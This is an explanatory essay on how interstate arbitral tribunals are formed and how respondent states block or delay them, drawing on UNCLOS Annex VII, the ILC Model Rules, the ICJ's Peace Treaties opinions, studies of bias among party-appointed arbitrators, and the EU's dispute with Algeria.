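# Appointing arbitrators and panelists in disputes between states, and how tribunals get blocked

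## How an interstate tribunal is formed and where it can be blocked

In interstate arbitration, a small tribunal, usually of three or five people, settles a legal dispute between two states, and its decision binds them both. The tribunal's members are called arbitrators, or often panelists in trade agreements. The state that starts the case is the complainant, and the other is the respondent. Governments have used arbitration for many kinds of disputes, including those over maritime boundaries, detained ships, tariffs and import quotas.

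An arbitral tribunal does not exist until its members are appointed, and under the usual procedure the respondent must help appoint them. A respondent government that wants no ruling therefore has an early chance to prevent one. A tribunal is blocked when it cannot form or continue because a party does not do something the rules require.

### Consent and participation

The judges of a standing court, such as the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, are in office before a dispute arises, so a state can file a case without first having to form a tribunal. A tribunal for a single case has to be formed after the dispute has begun, while the two governments are at odds.

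The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea offers both kinds of tribunal. Its parties may choose the ICJ, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (a standing court in Hamburg) or one of two forms of arbitration. If two parties have not chosen the same forum, their dispute goes to arbitration under the convention's Annex VII, usually before five members. Petrig (2026), in *Law of the Sea Arbitration*, found that only 55 states, out of 171 parties, had chosen a forum by 2025. Of the 15 arbitrations held under Annex VII, 13 went there by default. Because they have not agreed on another forum, states tend to end up with the kind of tribunal that needs their cooperation.

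Standing bodies are vulnerable in a different way, because someone must keep electing their members. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) stopped working in December 2019 because the United States would not agree to new members.

No state has to arbitrate without its consent. In older practice, the two sides consented after a dispute arose by signing a special agreement called a *compromis*, so a respondent could block arbitration by refusing to sign. Under many newer treaties, states consent in advance. A state that joins the law of the sea convention, for example, agrees to binding settlement of most later disputes about the convention, so a complainant can start a case alone.

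A respondent that has consented to arbitrate has a duty to cooperate in forming the tribunal, but its consent does not itself appoint any arbitrators. If it then names no arbitrator, it may well be breaching the treaty, but the complainant has no tribunal to rule on that question.

Once a tribunal is sitting, the respondent's absence matters much less. The International Law Commission's *Model Rules on Arbitral Procedure* (1958), a template for states by a UN body of jurists, allow a tribunal to decide a case against a party that stays away. The tribunal must first satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is sound in fact and law. A respondent that wants no ruling therefore does best to act before the tribunal exists.

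The remedy is a default rule, a treaty rule on what happens when a party fails to act in time. It often names an appointing authority, a person or body with power to fill a seat the parties have left empty. The Commission wanted such rules to bind states generally. According to its summary of the project, *Arbitral procedure* (2023), it proposed a convention in 1953, and the draft met considerable criticism in the UN General Assembly. One government had already objected, in comments to the Commission, that in arbitration as traditionally understood the parties select the arbitrators themselves. The Commission accepted in 1957 that its draft went further than most governments would agree to in advance, and turned the text into a set of models. A default rule therefore protects a complainant only if the particular treaty contains one.

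### The steps in order

Suppose states A and B have a treaty under which each may inspect listed sites in the other. A asks to inspect a site, B keeps the inspectors out, and A wants a ruling. In a three-seat tribunal, A and B each appoint one arbitrator, and a third person presides. In a five-seat tribunal, A and B still appoint one each, and one of the other three members presides. Arbitrators whom one side chooses alone are called party-appointed. The rest are called neutral members, and are chosen by agreement or by an outsider.

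State A begins by sending state B a written notice of its claim. If the treaty contains advance consent, A needs nothing from B at this point. If the treaty instead requires a later agreement to arbitrate (a *compromis*), B can refuse to sign, and the case stops. B may also accept that the treaty has an arbitration clause but deny that it covers this dispute, and then take no further part. Under the Model Rules, either state can take that question to the ICJ before a tribunal is formed, and to the tribunal afterwards. Without such a rule, B's objection stops the case just as refusing to sign would.

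Next, A appoints its own arbitrator. Under Annex VII, A does this in the notice itself and needs nothing from B. Some trade agreements give each party peremptory challenges, which let it veto a proposed panelist without giving a reason. If the number of vetoes is unlimited, B can reject one candidate after another. *Barriers to Panel Composition in RTA Dispute Settlement* (Falls, 2022), a survey of regional trade agreements (RTAs), describes how the United States delayed Mexico in this way for 16 months in a sugar dispute under the North American Free Trade Agreement.

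The most obvious way for B to block a case is to not appoint its arbitrator. Annex VII gives B 30 days to make the appointment. If a treaty has no default rule for filling B's seat, B's silence is enough to stop the case. On a three-member tribunal, this may leave two seats empty, because under some clauses the two party-appointed arbitrators choose the third. An appointing authority helps only if it has the power to fill the empty seat. When Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania refused to appoint anyone to the commissions under their peace treaties, the UN Secretary-General had authority to name only the third member, as the General Assembly resolution in the WorldCourts database shows. On a five-member tribunal, B's silence leaves a smaller share of the seats empty, but this doesn't help A unless the treaty lets the other four members sit without the fifth.

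B has more opportunity to block the neutral members, because it must agree to each of them. The larger tribunal has three, enough to outvote the two party-appointed arbitrators. B can block them while still answering every letter, by turning down A's names and proposing others that A is sure to reject. An outsider would have trouble telling this from honest disagreement.

Where the parties cannot agree, the treaty may provide for an appointing authority or for selection by lot. Names are usually drawn from a roster of possible panelists that the parties compiled before any dispute. If renewing the roster requires every party's consent, one state can let it lapse by withholding consent, leaving no names to draw. A state can do this years before anyone brings a case against it.

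In the three-seat tribunal the neutral member presides, so there is no further step. In the five-seat tribunal someone has to pick a president from among the three neutral members. Under the Model Rules, where the arbitrators choose their own president, the tribunal is constituted only once they have done so, even if all five already hold valid appointments.

Default rules roughly limit how long these delays can last. Under Annex VII, either party can ask the President of the law of the sea tribunal to fill B's seat 30 days after B received the notice, and to fill the neutral seats and the presidency after 60 days. Under the Model Rules, the President of the ICJ can appoint the missing arbitrators three months after the request for arbitration, and the tribunal's president if two more months pass without a choice. So if B does nothing, A should have a tribunal after about two months under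 Annex VII and about five under the Model Rules, plus the time the appointing authority takes. In both systems, A has to ask the appointing authority to act.

A seat can also become vacant later if an arbitrator dies, resigns or is removed after a challenge, which is a party's request to remove an arbitrator for lack of independence or impartiality. If B's arbitrator resigns halfway through the case and B names no successor, A faces the same problem it had at the third step, now with a year or more of work at risk.

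Under the Model Rules, the original appointment procedure also applies to vacancies, so the President of the ICJ can fill an empty seat. The case resumes where it stopped, though the new arbitrator may insist on repeating the oral hearings. A state may freely replace its own arbitrator only until the proceedings begin.

If a treaty does not say whether a tribunal can continue with empty seats, as a "truncated tribunal", the remaining members must decide. The law was unsettled when the Commission wrote its rules. In the *Summary record of the 438th meeting* (1958), one Commission member, Amado, pointed out that state practice was inconsistent and legal writers disagreed about the effect of an arbitrator's withdrawal.

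### Blocking and delaying

The same conduct by B can end a case under one treaty and cost A a few weeks under another.

| Respondent's tactic | Stops the case if | Only delays it if |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint nobody | no one else may fill the respondent's seat | an appointing authority, a lot or the complainant fills it after a deadline |
| Refuse every chair | the chair needs both parties' agreement, with no fallback | an outsider or a lot decides after a deadline |
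| Let the roster lapse | the default rule works only with names from the roster | the draw can use names that the complainant has proposed |
| Veto candidates | vetoes are unlimited and reach every available candidate | vetoes are limited, or do not apply to people on an existing roster |
| Empty a seat | no default rule covers later vacancies and the others cannot act alone | the original default rule applies again, or the others may continue |
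| Refuse to elect members of a standing body | election needs every state's consent and too few members remain to hear a case | a majority can elect, or enough members remain |

One way to tell delay from blocking is to ask whether A can work out, on the day it sends its notice, the latest date by which it will have a tribunal. If it can, B can only delay the process, but if the date depends on B changing its mind, B can block it.

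The European Union's complaint against the Southern African Customs Union over restrictions on poultry imports shows how long delay alone can hold up a panel. The agreement allowed 25 days to form the panel, but it took nearly 20 months, according to Falls. By the EU's account, the customs union named no panelist when the EU wanted to restart the process in November 2020. The EU then asked the appointing authority, the chair of a joint committee, to appoint one, and three days later the customs union made its own appointment. It then rejected the person the two party-appointed panelists had found to chair the panel. The EU went back to the same official, who drew a name by lot within about a week.

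Those refusals account for roughly four of the 20 months. The parties had earlier agreed to a suspension because of COVID-19, which lasted more than six months, and nearly nine months passed between the choice of the third panelist and the formal composition of the panel. The default rule worked quickly both times the EU used it, but most of the delay had other causes, so a rule for filling empty seats would not have prevented it.

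### Why delay favours the respondent

A disputed measure normally stays in force while the two governments argue about who will judge it. If state B has barred state A's inspectors, for example, they remain barred during that argument, so B has what it wanted.

In trade law, B may never face retaliation for that time. Brewster's *The Remedy Gap* (2011) explains that a WTO complainant can retaliate only after the procedure is over, and only for the harm that continues from then on. When Ecuador won against the European Communities over bananas, the arbitrators let it count only the injury that followed the Communities' failure to comply with the ruling. Brewster describes this as an option to violate the rules for as long as the case lasts. A respondent with that option has little reason to settle unless the complainant compensates it. Her argument concerns the full length of WTO cases, but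 the months before a panel exists are worth as much to a respondent as the months after.

She argues that even a government negotiating sincerely considers how long it could otherwise keep the measure. She accepts that many states do negotiate sincerely, and she does not claim that they routinely litigate to buy time. She also does not think that damages for past harm would fully solve the problem, because a government may expect its successor to pay them.

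These forward-looking remedies grew out of practice in the 1950s and 1960s under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, and Vidigal (2025), in *Not So Member-driven After All*, finds them in virtually every trade agreement today. The chapter *Remedies* contrasts GATT practice with the stricter rule of general international law, under which a state that breaks the law owes full reparation for the injury. Since the treaty between A and B is not a trade agreement, B might owe A something for the lost inspection, but it is hard to say what sum would make up for it. B may also have emptied the building by the time a tribunal sits. A tribunal could order B to leave the site untouched in the meantime, but A cannot get that order until the tribunal is formed, unless the treaty gives another court the power to issue it.

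Respondents can also use delay to win concessions. Under the GATT, a respondent could hold up a panel by not agreeing to its creation. Brazil requested one in August 1988 to challenge American tariffs of 100 percent, which the trade scholar Robert Hudec considered a clear breach. The United States refused until February 1989, after more than 60 countries had supported Brazil, and the panelists' names were not announced until that September. The tariffs ended in July 1990, after Brazil had promised the patent legislation that Washington wanted, and Brazil withdrew its complaint. Falls counts eight complainants whose requests for a panel respondents blocked or delayed between May 1985 and April 1989. He also notes that the great majority of GATT cases ended well, although any respondent could have blocked or delayed a panel.

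Nobody knows how many disputes have been blocked. Of the nearly 400 regional trade agreements in force in 2022, more than 250 provided for tribunals of this kind, and states had never used most of those provisions. This is partly because states with a choice of forum have usually preferred the WTO. But most of the agreements do not require governments to publish even a request for a panel, and a government that expects a block may decide not to file at all, which leaves no record. The known cases can therefore only understate the problem. They probably understate it most for the worst treaties, because a complainant has the least reason to try where the text plainly lets the respondent block a tribunal.

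## Arbitrators appointed by the parties

Party-appointed seats, which a respondent can leave empty, exist because governments asked for them. Britain and the United States each named arbitrators under the Jay Treaty of 1794, which dealt with claims left over from the American War of Independence, and later treaties kept the practice. Brower and Rosenberg's *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale* traces it through the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the statute of the ICJ. A state that has no judge of its own nationality at the ICJ may appoint a judge ad hoc for its case.

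### Why states want a member of their own

A government that agrees to arbitrate gives up control over the result. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, suggests that having a say in who sits on the tribunal partly makes up for this. One of her examples is the *Alabama* arbitration, in which the United States sought compensation from Britain for supplying warships to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Each government appointed one of the five arbitrators, and the tribunal ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold. V. V. Veeder, an English arbitrator whom Rogers quotes, believed that without those two appointments there would have been no treaty, arbitration or award.

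Each government appointed one of the five arbitrators. Its appointee would hear what the neutral members said in private and could respond, though one seat was not enough to protect the government from losing.

That matters most when a case depends on one side's own law. Suppose state B defends its refusal to admit state A's inspectors by saying that its constitution forbids officials to enter private buildings without a warrant. B's lawyers can explain the rule at the hearing, but a member trained in B's law can also explain it during deliberations, when the lawyers are not in the room. Rogers adds that the practice began partly as a guard against bias, since a tribunal with a member from each side would not leave out either side's legal culture.

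Brower and Rosenberg also expect a government to accept a loss more readily if it helped to create the tribunal. This would be valuable between states, where a winner often cannot enforce an award, but they argue the point without measuring it. The nearest figures come from a 2017 survey of arbitration users by the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner, which Rogers cites. Among respondents, 79% thought party appointment gave a party more confidence in the process, and 66% wanted to keep it. Only 7% had a lot of confidence in arbitral institutions to make good appointments. The survey measured how people felt about the process, and a government that feels confident beforehand may still refuse to comply after it loses.

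### What a party-appointed arbitrator may not do

All the major sets of international arbitration rules now require every arbitrator to be independent and impartial, including those one side chose. A party-appointed arbitrator therefore may not advocate for the state that appointed them, take instructions from it or tell it what the tribunal discussed in private.

A state may look for an arbitrator whose known views suit its case. *Dissenting for career advancement* (Peinhardt and Miller, 2026) cites two practitioners, Doak Bishop and Lucy Reed, who distinguish general sympathy for one side from positive bias or prejudice. They regard such bias or prejudice as the most basic ground for disqualifying an arbitrator. The distinction is hard to enforce in practice, because a government can usually get what it wants by choosing a sympathetic arbitrator and then saying nothing.

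In 1903 the United States and Britain, which then represented Canada's interests, each appointed three members of a tribunal to settle the boundary between Alaska and Canada. One American appointee, George Turner, had publicly endorsed the American position. Another, Elihu Root, was the serving Secretary of War. According to Rogers, President Theodore Roosevelt also sent his appointees "personal and confidential" instructions about the result he wanted, and Root reportedly passed a British arbitrator's private views back to Washington.

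States can also put subtler pressure on the arbitrators they appoint. In *Loewen*, a Canadian investor's claim against the United States, American officials met their preferred arbitrator before he accepted the post. He later recalled them saying that if the United States lost the case, it could lose its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. The formal remedy for such conduct is to challenge the arbitrator for bias, but the other side has to know about it first. The arbitrator in *Loewen* described the meeting only after the United States had won.

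### Counting the votes

The damage a partisan arbitrator can do depends on the number of other votes. In the worst case, every party-appointed arbitrator always votes for the side that appointed them. Tribunals normally decide by majority, so the tribunal's design then determines whose votes decide the case. The last column of the table covers the case where the respondent appoints nobody and an appointing authority fills the respondent's seats with neutral members.

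| Design | Majority | If all appointees back their own side | If neutral members fill the respondent's seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One appointee each, one neutral member | 2 of 3 | the neutral member decides | the complainant needs one of two neutral votes, the respondent both |
| One appointee each, three neutral members | 3 of 5 | any two neutral members decide | the complainant needs two of four neutral votes, the respondent three |
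| Two appointees each, one neutral member | 3 of 5 | the neutral member decides | the complainant needs one of three neutral votes, the respondent all three |
| Three appointees each, no neutral member | 4 of 6 | a tie | the complainant needs one of three neutral votes, and the respondent can only tie |

On a three-seat tribunal, the two partisans' votes cancel out and one person decides the case. The same is true of a five-seat tribunal on which each side appoints two members. If each side appoints only one of the five, the partisans' votes still cancel out, but three neutral members decide the case. Annex VII uses this design, and Petrig found that all but one of the 15 tribunals had five members. Each side may appoint one of its own nationals, but the three neutral members must come from other countries unless the parties agree otherwise.

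On a three-member tribunal, the two party appointees can outvote the neutral member only if they agree with each other. On an Annex VII tribunal, they also need one neutral member to join them. The Alaska tribunal had no neutral members, so the United States could win only if a British appointee voted with the American ones. Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice of England, did so, and the United States won by four votes to two.

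The table treats every case as a choice between two outcomes, but many cases have more. If A asks for 100 million dollars, B offers nothing and the neutral member of a three-seat tribunal thinks 40 million is right, no figure has a majority. Unless the rules let the president decide alone, the neutral member has to persuade one of the party appointees, and a stubborn appointee can use that to bargain. Three neutral members who agree on a figure can form a majority without either party appointee.

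The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force from 1994 to 2020, gave each side two appointees and added a chair, but it reversed their nationalities. In a dispute between Mexico and the United States, Mexico had to choose two Americans and the United States two Mexicans. An American panelist whom Mexico had chosen might feel drawn to the United States by nationality and to Mexico by the appointment. Each government also had a reason to look for people on the other side with a name for independence, since a loyal citizen of the opponent was no use to it. If all four panelists voted by nationality, or all four by appointment, the chair would still decide. The rule could change who sat on a panel, but not the arithmetic. (NAFTA's panels stalled for other reasons, in the rest of its selection procedure.)

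### Paulsson's objection and the reply

Paulsson (2009), in *Are Unilateral Appointments Defensible?*, argues that no side should appoint an arbitrator alone. Jan Paulsson, a prominent arbitrator, wrote mainly about commercial cases but extends the criticism to judges ad hoc at the ICJ. In his view, arbitration is legitimate because both parties trust the arbitrator, and a party has no reason to trust someone its opponent picked. Mourre (2010), in *Are unilateral appointments defensible?*, reports that Paulsson made the same case in a lecture at Miami in April 2010, where he called the practice incompatible with impartial dispute resolution.

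Paulsson considers two common defences of party appointment, that three arbitrators are better than one and that parties want arbitrators with special knowledge. He replies that a tribunal chosen jointly or by a neutral body can also have three members and the expertise the parties want, so party appointment adds only an adversarial element to the deliberations. It may even make the award harder to accept. The loser of a 2–1 decision is likely to think that its own good arbitrator was outvoted by the opponent's bad one and a deceived chair, whereas it would have had an equal say in choosing a sole arbitrator.

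He would have the parties choose every arbitrator jointly or leave the choice to a neutral body. Since he doubts that parties will give up appointing their own arbitrators, he also proposes ways to limit the harm. A treaty could bar each side's nationals from serving, or require both sides to choose from a long list of vetted people, as the Court of Arbitration for Sport does. An institution could also hide from arbitrators which side appointed them.

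Brower and Rosenberg answer that the right plainly exists, because two centuries of treaties and all the major arbitration rules contain it. They also think Paulsson exaggerates the danger, because an arbitrator with a reputation for bias loses influence over colleagues, and a party therefore gains little from one guaranteed vote out of three. They distrust Paulsson's lists because they expect them to favour people close to governments or to the institution that keeps the list. They believe a losing party is more likely to accept the authority of a tribunal the parties chose themselves than of one chosen by others.

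The long record of party appointments shows that states want the right to appoint arbitrators, which Paulsson does not deny, but it cannot show that the practice produces fair decisions. States' preference still matters for treaty design because they can decline to join a treaty. Paulsson concedes that letting each side name someone familiar with its legal system may persuade more parties to submit to a new tribunal, but he thinks mature institutions should be able to do without party appointments.

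In discussing whether the loser will accept a decision, Brower and Rosenberg focus on a party's confidence in its own appointee, while Paulsson focuses on its distrust of the opponent's. A five-member tribunal with three neutral members eases Paulsson's worry about 2–1 decisions, because a government loses there only if at least two members its opponent did not choose alone vote against it.

Veeder was at first persuaded by Paulsson's side but later changed his mind, according to an American Bar Association newsletter (ABA, 2024). By 2013 he was calling the party-appointed arbitrator a keystone of the system. Rogers accepts that such arbitrators have a bias but still defends them. She argues that small groups that value consensus tend to overlook objections, and that a member disposed to take one side's arguments seriously will raise those objections.

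### Dissents and loyalty in investment cases

Most of the evidence on how party appointees behave comes from cases that foreign investors bring against governments, usually before three arbitrators, of whom each side appoints one. In *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, van den Berg (2015) restates his 2009 count of about 150 published decisions. In 34 of them (22%), a party-appointed arbitrator wrote a separate opinion, and every time the losing side had appointed that arbitrator. If the winner's appointee had been equally likely to dissent, the chance of this result would be about one in 17 billion.

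Brower and Rosenberg point to the other 78% of decisions, in which the loser's appointee wrote no dissent. They also note that judges on the highest national courts dissent more often, for example in 62% of cases at the US Supreme Court. Albert Jan van den Berg replies that the parties do not appoint those judges, and that the dissent rate in commercial arbitration is only about 8%. Some of the 34 opinions concerned small matters. In *Wena v Egypt* the dissenter agreed with the whole award except the quarterly compounding of interest. Van den Berg finds the pattern more worrying because of this, since he sees no reason to write separately about such a point.

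A newer and larger count by Peinhardt and Miller is less lopsided. It covers the investor-state cases completed by 2022, 14% of which had dissents. In their first dissents, arbitrators appointed by investors sided with the investor 70% of the time, and those appointed by governments sided with the government 76% of the time. Peinhardt and Miller say different cases or coding may explain the gap from van den Berg's 100%.

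Dissent also goes with later work. After a dissent in favour of the investor, an arbitrator's chance of a later appointment by an investor was 19 percentage points higher. The equivalent figure for governments was 27 points. Dissenters were less likely to become presiding arbitrators. These are correlations, and Peinhardt and Miller do not claim that the dissents caused the appointments. (The most frequent dissenter in their data, with ten, is Charles Brower.)

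None of these counts explains why appointees lean towards their own side. Governments and investors may choose people who already agree with them, which Brower and Rosenberg call good preparation by counsel. Van den Berg doubts that a shared outlook could explain a score of 100%, but it could if both sides chose carefully and arbitrators dissented only when they felt strongly. Alternatively, being appointed may change how a person judges the case.

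Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They gave professional arbitrators a short description of an invented case and asked how the parties should share the costs of the arbitration. They randomly told some participants that one of the parties had appointed them, and others that they had a blind appointment, in which an arbitrator does not know who made the choice. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar views beforehand. Puig (2016), in *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, reports that among 266 participants, those with a party appointment were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay.

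This is the best evidence that appointment itself creates some loyalty, though it comes from a survey in which respondents had nothing at stake. Arbitrators also have wide discretion over costs, and the effect may be smaller where the law gives a clearer answer. Puig acknowledges that the experiment cannot show how one member's bias affects the whole tribunal's decision. Rogers calls most of the empirical work in this field deeply flawed.

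### Votes in disputes between states

An investment arbitrator can build a career on appointments from only investors or only governments, because the two are always on opposite sides. Disputes between states have no such fixed sides, since a government that complains this year may be the respondent in the next case. The pool of arbitrators is small here too, though. Petrig found that 80 appointments to Annex VII tribunals went to only 48 people, one of whom served six times. The choice tested in Puig and Strezhnev's experiment should also matter less, because under Annex VII the parties normally split the tribunal's expenses equally. But an arbitrator's sense of owing something to the party that appointed them probably doesn't depend on whether the other side is a company or a state.

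In interstate cases, nationality can also influence judges, and their votes allow this to be measured. Posner and de Figueiredo (2004), in *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?*, studied 56 cases in which ICJ judges had voted on substantive questions. Judges voted for a party about 50% of the time when they had no connection to it, and 85 to 90% of the time when it was their home state. A 1969 study by Il Ro Suh, which they cite, put the home-state figure at 82%. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, examined cases from 2005 to 2016 and also found strong evidence that judges favour their home or appointing states.

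These figures show a strong lean toward the home state, but they do not show that appointment caused it. Elected ICJ judges do not owe their seats to a party in the case, and a judge may find the home state's arguments convincing because of shared legal training. Treaty drafters should still assume that when a state appoints one of its nationals, that person will usually vote for it.

Posner and de Figueiredo point out that national judges' bias towards their own states may do little harm at the ICJ, where the two national judges cancel each other out and 13 or so others decide. A five-seat tribunal has only three neutral members, and a three-seat tribunal has one. Posner and de Figueiredo also found that judges favour states whose wealth and political system resemble those of their own country. This bias can affect neutral members, and no opposing vote is guaranteed to cancel it. A government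 therefore has good reason to fight harder over the neutral seats than over its own.

### When a right to appoint becomes a veto

A respondent could still block a case if party appointment were abolished. If the parties had to choose every member jointly, the respondent could refuse to agree to any of them, whereas under party appointment it cannot stop the claimant from appointing its own arbitrator. Both Paulsson's reform and party appointment need a neutral body that appoints members when the parties do not.

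Where an outside body can fill an empty seat, refusing to appoint is a poor tactic. In October 2013, Malta brought an Annex VII case against São Tomé and Príncipe over a ship, the *Duzgit Integrity*, and the two states agreed on a three-seat tribunal. *UNCLOS Annex VII Arbitration* (Beckman and Bernard 2014) reports that São Tomé named nobody within the time allowed. That December, the President of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appointed one of its judges, James Kateka, to the empty seat. Malta kept the arbitrator it had chosen, while São Tomé lost the chance to pick a sympathetic arbitrator or one of its own nationals, since the President may not appoint a national of either party.

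If nobody else may fill the seat, B can block the whole case by refusing to appoint an arbitrator, and it gives up nothing by doing so.

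## Treaties that name no one to fill an empty seat

After the Second World War, three governments refused to fill their seats, and the ICJ had to decide whether their treaties allowed the other side to proceed without them.

### The Peace Treaties opinions

In their peace treaties with the Allied powers, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania promised to respect human rights and fundamental freedoms. By 1949 several Allied governments were accusing them of breaking that promise, and the three denied it. Under the treaties, a dispute of this kind went first to three Allied heads of mission in the country's capital. If they did not resolve it within two months, either party could refer it to a commission, which was in effect an arbitral tribunal.

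The ICJ's *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania (Second Phase)* (1950) reproduces the clause. Each commission was to have "one representative of each party and a third member selected by mutual agreement". If the parties did not agree on the third member within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. The clause contained no rule for a party that failed to name its own representative.

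The three governments named nobody and said they had no legal duty to do so. In October 1949 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding answer to a legal question. The Assembly's first two questions were whether disputes existed under the treaties and, if so, whether the three governments had to appoint representatives. The other two were whether the Secretary-General could appoint the third member if the governments had still not appointed representatives 30 days after the Court's answer, and whether the resulting commission of two could give a binding decision.

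In *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania (First Phase)* (1950), the ICJ answered yes to the first two questions on 30 March, by eleven votes to three. The three governments had denied that there was any dispute, but the Court found that there was one because some states had made charges and others had rejected them. It also found that the conditions for the commission stage were met, so the three governments had to appoint their commission members. Judges Winiarski, Zoričić and Krylov dissented because they thought the Court should have declined to answer.

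Thirty days passed without an appointment. On 18 July the Court answered the third question, holding by eleven votes to two that the Secretary-General could not act.

The Court thought that the ordinary meaning of "third member", and the normal practice of arbitration, put the two national appointments first. Supporters of a wider power had argued that the term meant the neutral member, whom the Secretary-General could name at any time, and the Court accepted that the literal words did not completely exclude this. But the Secretary-General's power came solely from the parties' agreement, so the Court construed it strictly. It covered a failure by the two parties to agree on a neutral member, but not the "much more serious case" of a complete refusal to cooperate.

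An appointment would also have produced a commission of two, while the treaties called for three members deciding by majority. Two members can decide only if they agree, so the accusing state's representative could have blocked any decision.

The Court acknowledged that the three governments were breaching the treaties and that a breach has legal consequences, but it did not accept that the breach gave the Secretary-General more power. It wrote that its task was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them". It therefore did not answer the fourth question. The accusing governments had an opinion that the other side was violating the disputes clause, but they still had no tribunal to hear the human rights charges.

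Counting the votes weakens the objection to a two-member commission. Assume again that the complainant's appointee always votes for the complainant. If the neutral member finds a violation, the two agree and the complainant wins, as it would have before a full commission. If the neutral member finds no violation, the two split and there is no decision. The empty seat would then deprive the respondent of a binding ruling in its favour, but on a yes-or-no question it would never turn a win into a defeat. The respondent could also avoid this disadvantage by appointing someone.

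### Judge Read's dissent

Judges Read and Azevedo dissented from the second opinion. Read (1950), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Read*, argued that the parties had created compulsory arbitration. The clause sent a dispute to a commission at either party's request, and he saw no requirement that the other party be willing to cooperate. He took "third" to mean neutral, as lawyers do in "third party". On that reading, the Secretary-General could act once the parties had gone a month without agreeing on the neutral member, and that month had passed.

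Read regarded a seat on the commission as both a privilege and a duty of each party. He thought a government could give up the privilege but could not destroy the treaty by doing so. He compared the majority's result with the escape clauses in arms limitation treaties, which release a state acting in good faith when another state defaults. In his view, the majority had in effect written an escape clause that only the defaulting state could use. He also said that existing law did not let a government profit from its own wrong, citing a judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor.

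The United States and Britain had also cited to the Court many precedents in which a party could not stop an arbitration by withdrawing its member partway through. Read thought the principle applied even more strongly at the outset, when a tribunal deals largely with matters like pay and premises. The majority replied that those precedents concerned validly formed tribunals. If that distinction holds, a government can block a case more reliably by never appointing an arbitrator than by appointing one and then withdrawing them, because a truncated tribunal may be able to carry on after a withdrawal.

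The majority's reading of the text is defensible, and Read conceded that either interpretation was possible. The majority is less convincing on how governments behave. Warned that its answer would endanger many other arbitration clauses drafted on the same model, it called the risk small because each party normally has a direct interest in appointing its own member. But in earlier practice, as Read pointed out, governments appointed members because a tribunal would otherwise decide the case without their representative, and the Court's answer removed that reason.

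### Scelle's plan and the Model Rules

The International Law Commission began to debate a remedy on the day of the second opinion (*70th meeting*, 1950). Its special rapporteur on arbitral procedure, the French jurist Georges Scelle, had dated his report, *Procédure arbitrale* (Scelle, 1950), 21 March, nine days before the first opinion, so he did not write it in reply to the Court. He was working on the same problem, and the opinions gave his colleagues a fresh example.

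The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 73rd meeting* (1950) sets out Scelle's plan and the resistance to it three days later. Traditionally, the *compromis* came first and usually set up the tribunal. Scelle wanted to reverse the order, so that a state's earlier promise to arbitrate would be the basis for forming the tribunal, which would then write the *compromis* if the parties could not agree on one. He told his colleagues that litigants were never honest. Under his plan, governments could arrange matters as they liked while they acted in good faith, but once they stopped, some other organ had to act in their place, because a state that had promised to arbitrate "must no longer be left a loophole".

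Gilberto Amado of Brazil said he agreed with Scelle but did not see how to change what states did in practice. Many had refused to accept the full compulsory jurisdiction of the court at The Hague, and he feared they would lose interest in arbitration if the Commission aimed too high. Ricardo Alfaro of Panama supported Scelle from experience. At a conference of American states in Havana in 1928, he had proposed a system with no way out of arbitration, and the conference had turned it down.

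Jean Spiropoulos of Greece said that governments wanted to keep some freedom of action, including the freedom "not to appoint an arbitrator" or to withdraw one later. He nevertheless came to support Scelle's idea during the same meeting, reasoning that a state that disliked the proposed convention could choose not to sign it.

Governments still objected, so the proposed convention became a set of model rules. A government that signed would have given up the option of stalling in disputes it could not yet foresee. The International Law Commission could have softened the text to attract signatures, but according to its own history it believed this would probably alter the whole concept of the draft. In November 1958 the General Assembly took note of the Model Rules and brought them to governments' attention for "consideration and use".

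Article 3 of the Model Rules closes the gap that made the peace treaties' appointment procedure fail. Once the three-month deadline has passed, the President of the ICJ may appoint arbitrators, whatever the reason for the delay. This power covers every arbitrator "not yet designated", including the respondent's own, so the question of whether the national members must be appointed first does not arise. If the President is a national of one of the parties, the Vice-President makes the appointments. If the Vice-President cannot do so either, the oldest judge who is a national of neither party does. Where the parties have never agreed on the make-up of the tribunal, the President decides it after consulting them. The number of members must be odd, and preferably five.

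Under such a rule, the ICJ's President could have filled both missing seats on each peace treaty commission. But the International Law Commission's rules are only models, so a seat can still stay empty under any treaty that neither adopts them nor has its own default rule.

### The EU and Algeria

One such treaty is the European Union's association agreement with Algeria, in force since 2005. It is one of the Euro-Mediterranean agreements between the EU and its Mediterranean neighbours. A side that wants arbitration appoints an arbitrator and notifies the other side, which under Article 100(4) "must then appoint a second arbitrator within two months". Falls found no procedure in the agreement for when the other side fails to do so.

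The Association Council, the agreement's joint political body, appoints the third arbitrator, according to EU Reporter's *EU launches arbitration proceedings against Algeria's trade and investment restrictions* (2025). Councils of this type normally act by agreement between the two sides, which would give Algeria a second opportunity to block. Even Read's reasoning would not get the EU a tribunal, because the Algerian clause, unlike the peace treaties, gives no outsider such as the Secretary-General the power to name the third member.

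The EU has now used the clause twice. It had complained about Algerian trade restrictions since 2015, and in March 2021 it notified Algeria that it had appointed an arbitrator. It invited Algeria to do the same and to help choose a chair. The two-month deadline passed in May 2021. The EU reported that the two sides had stepped up technical talks on an amicable solution, but Falls records that Algeria had still not appointed anyone in October 2022.

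Accounts differ on what became of that first case. Eunews (2024) treats the case as having ended in 2021 and says Algeria imposed new restrictions immediately afterwards. But Falls described it as pending more than a year after that. Neither mentions a panel or a ruling.

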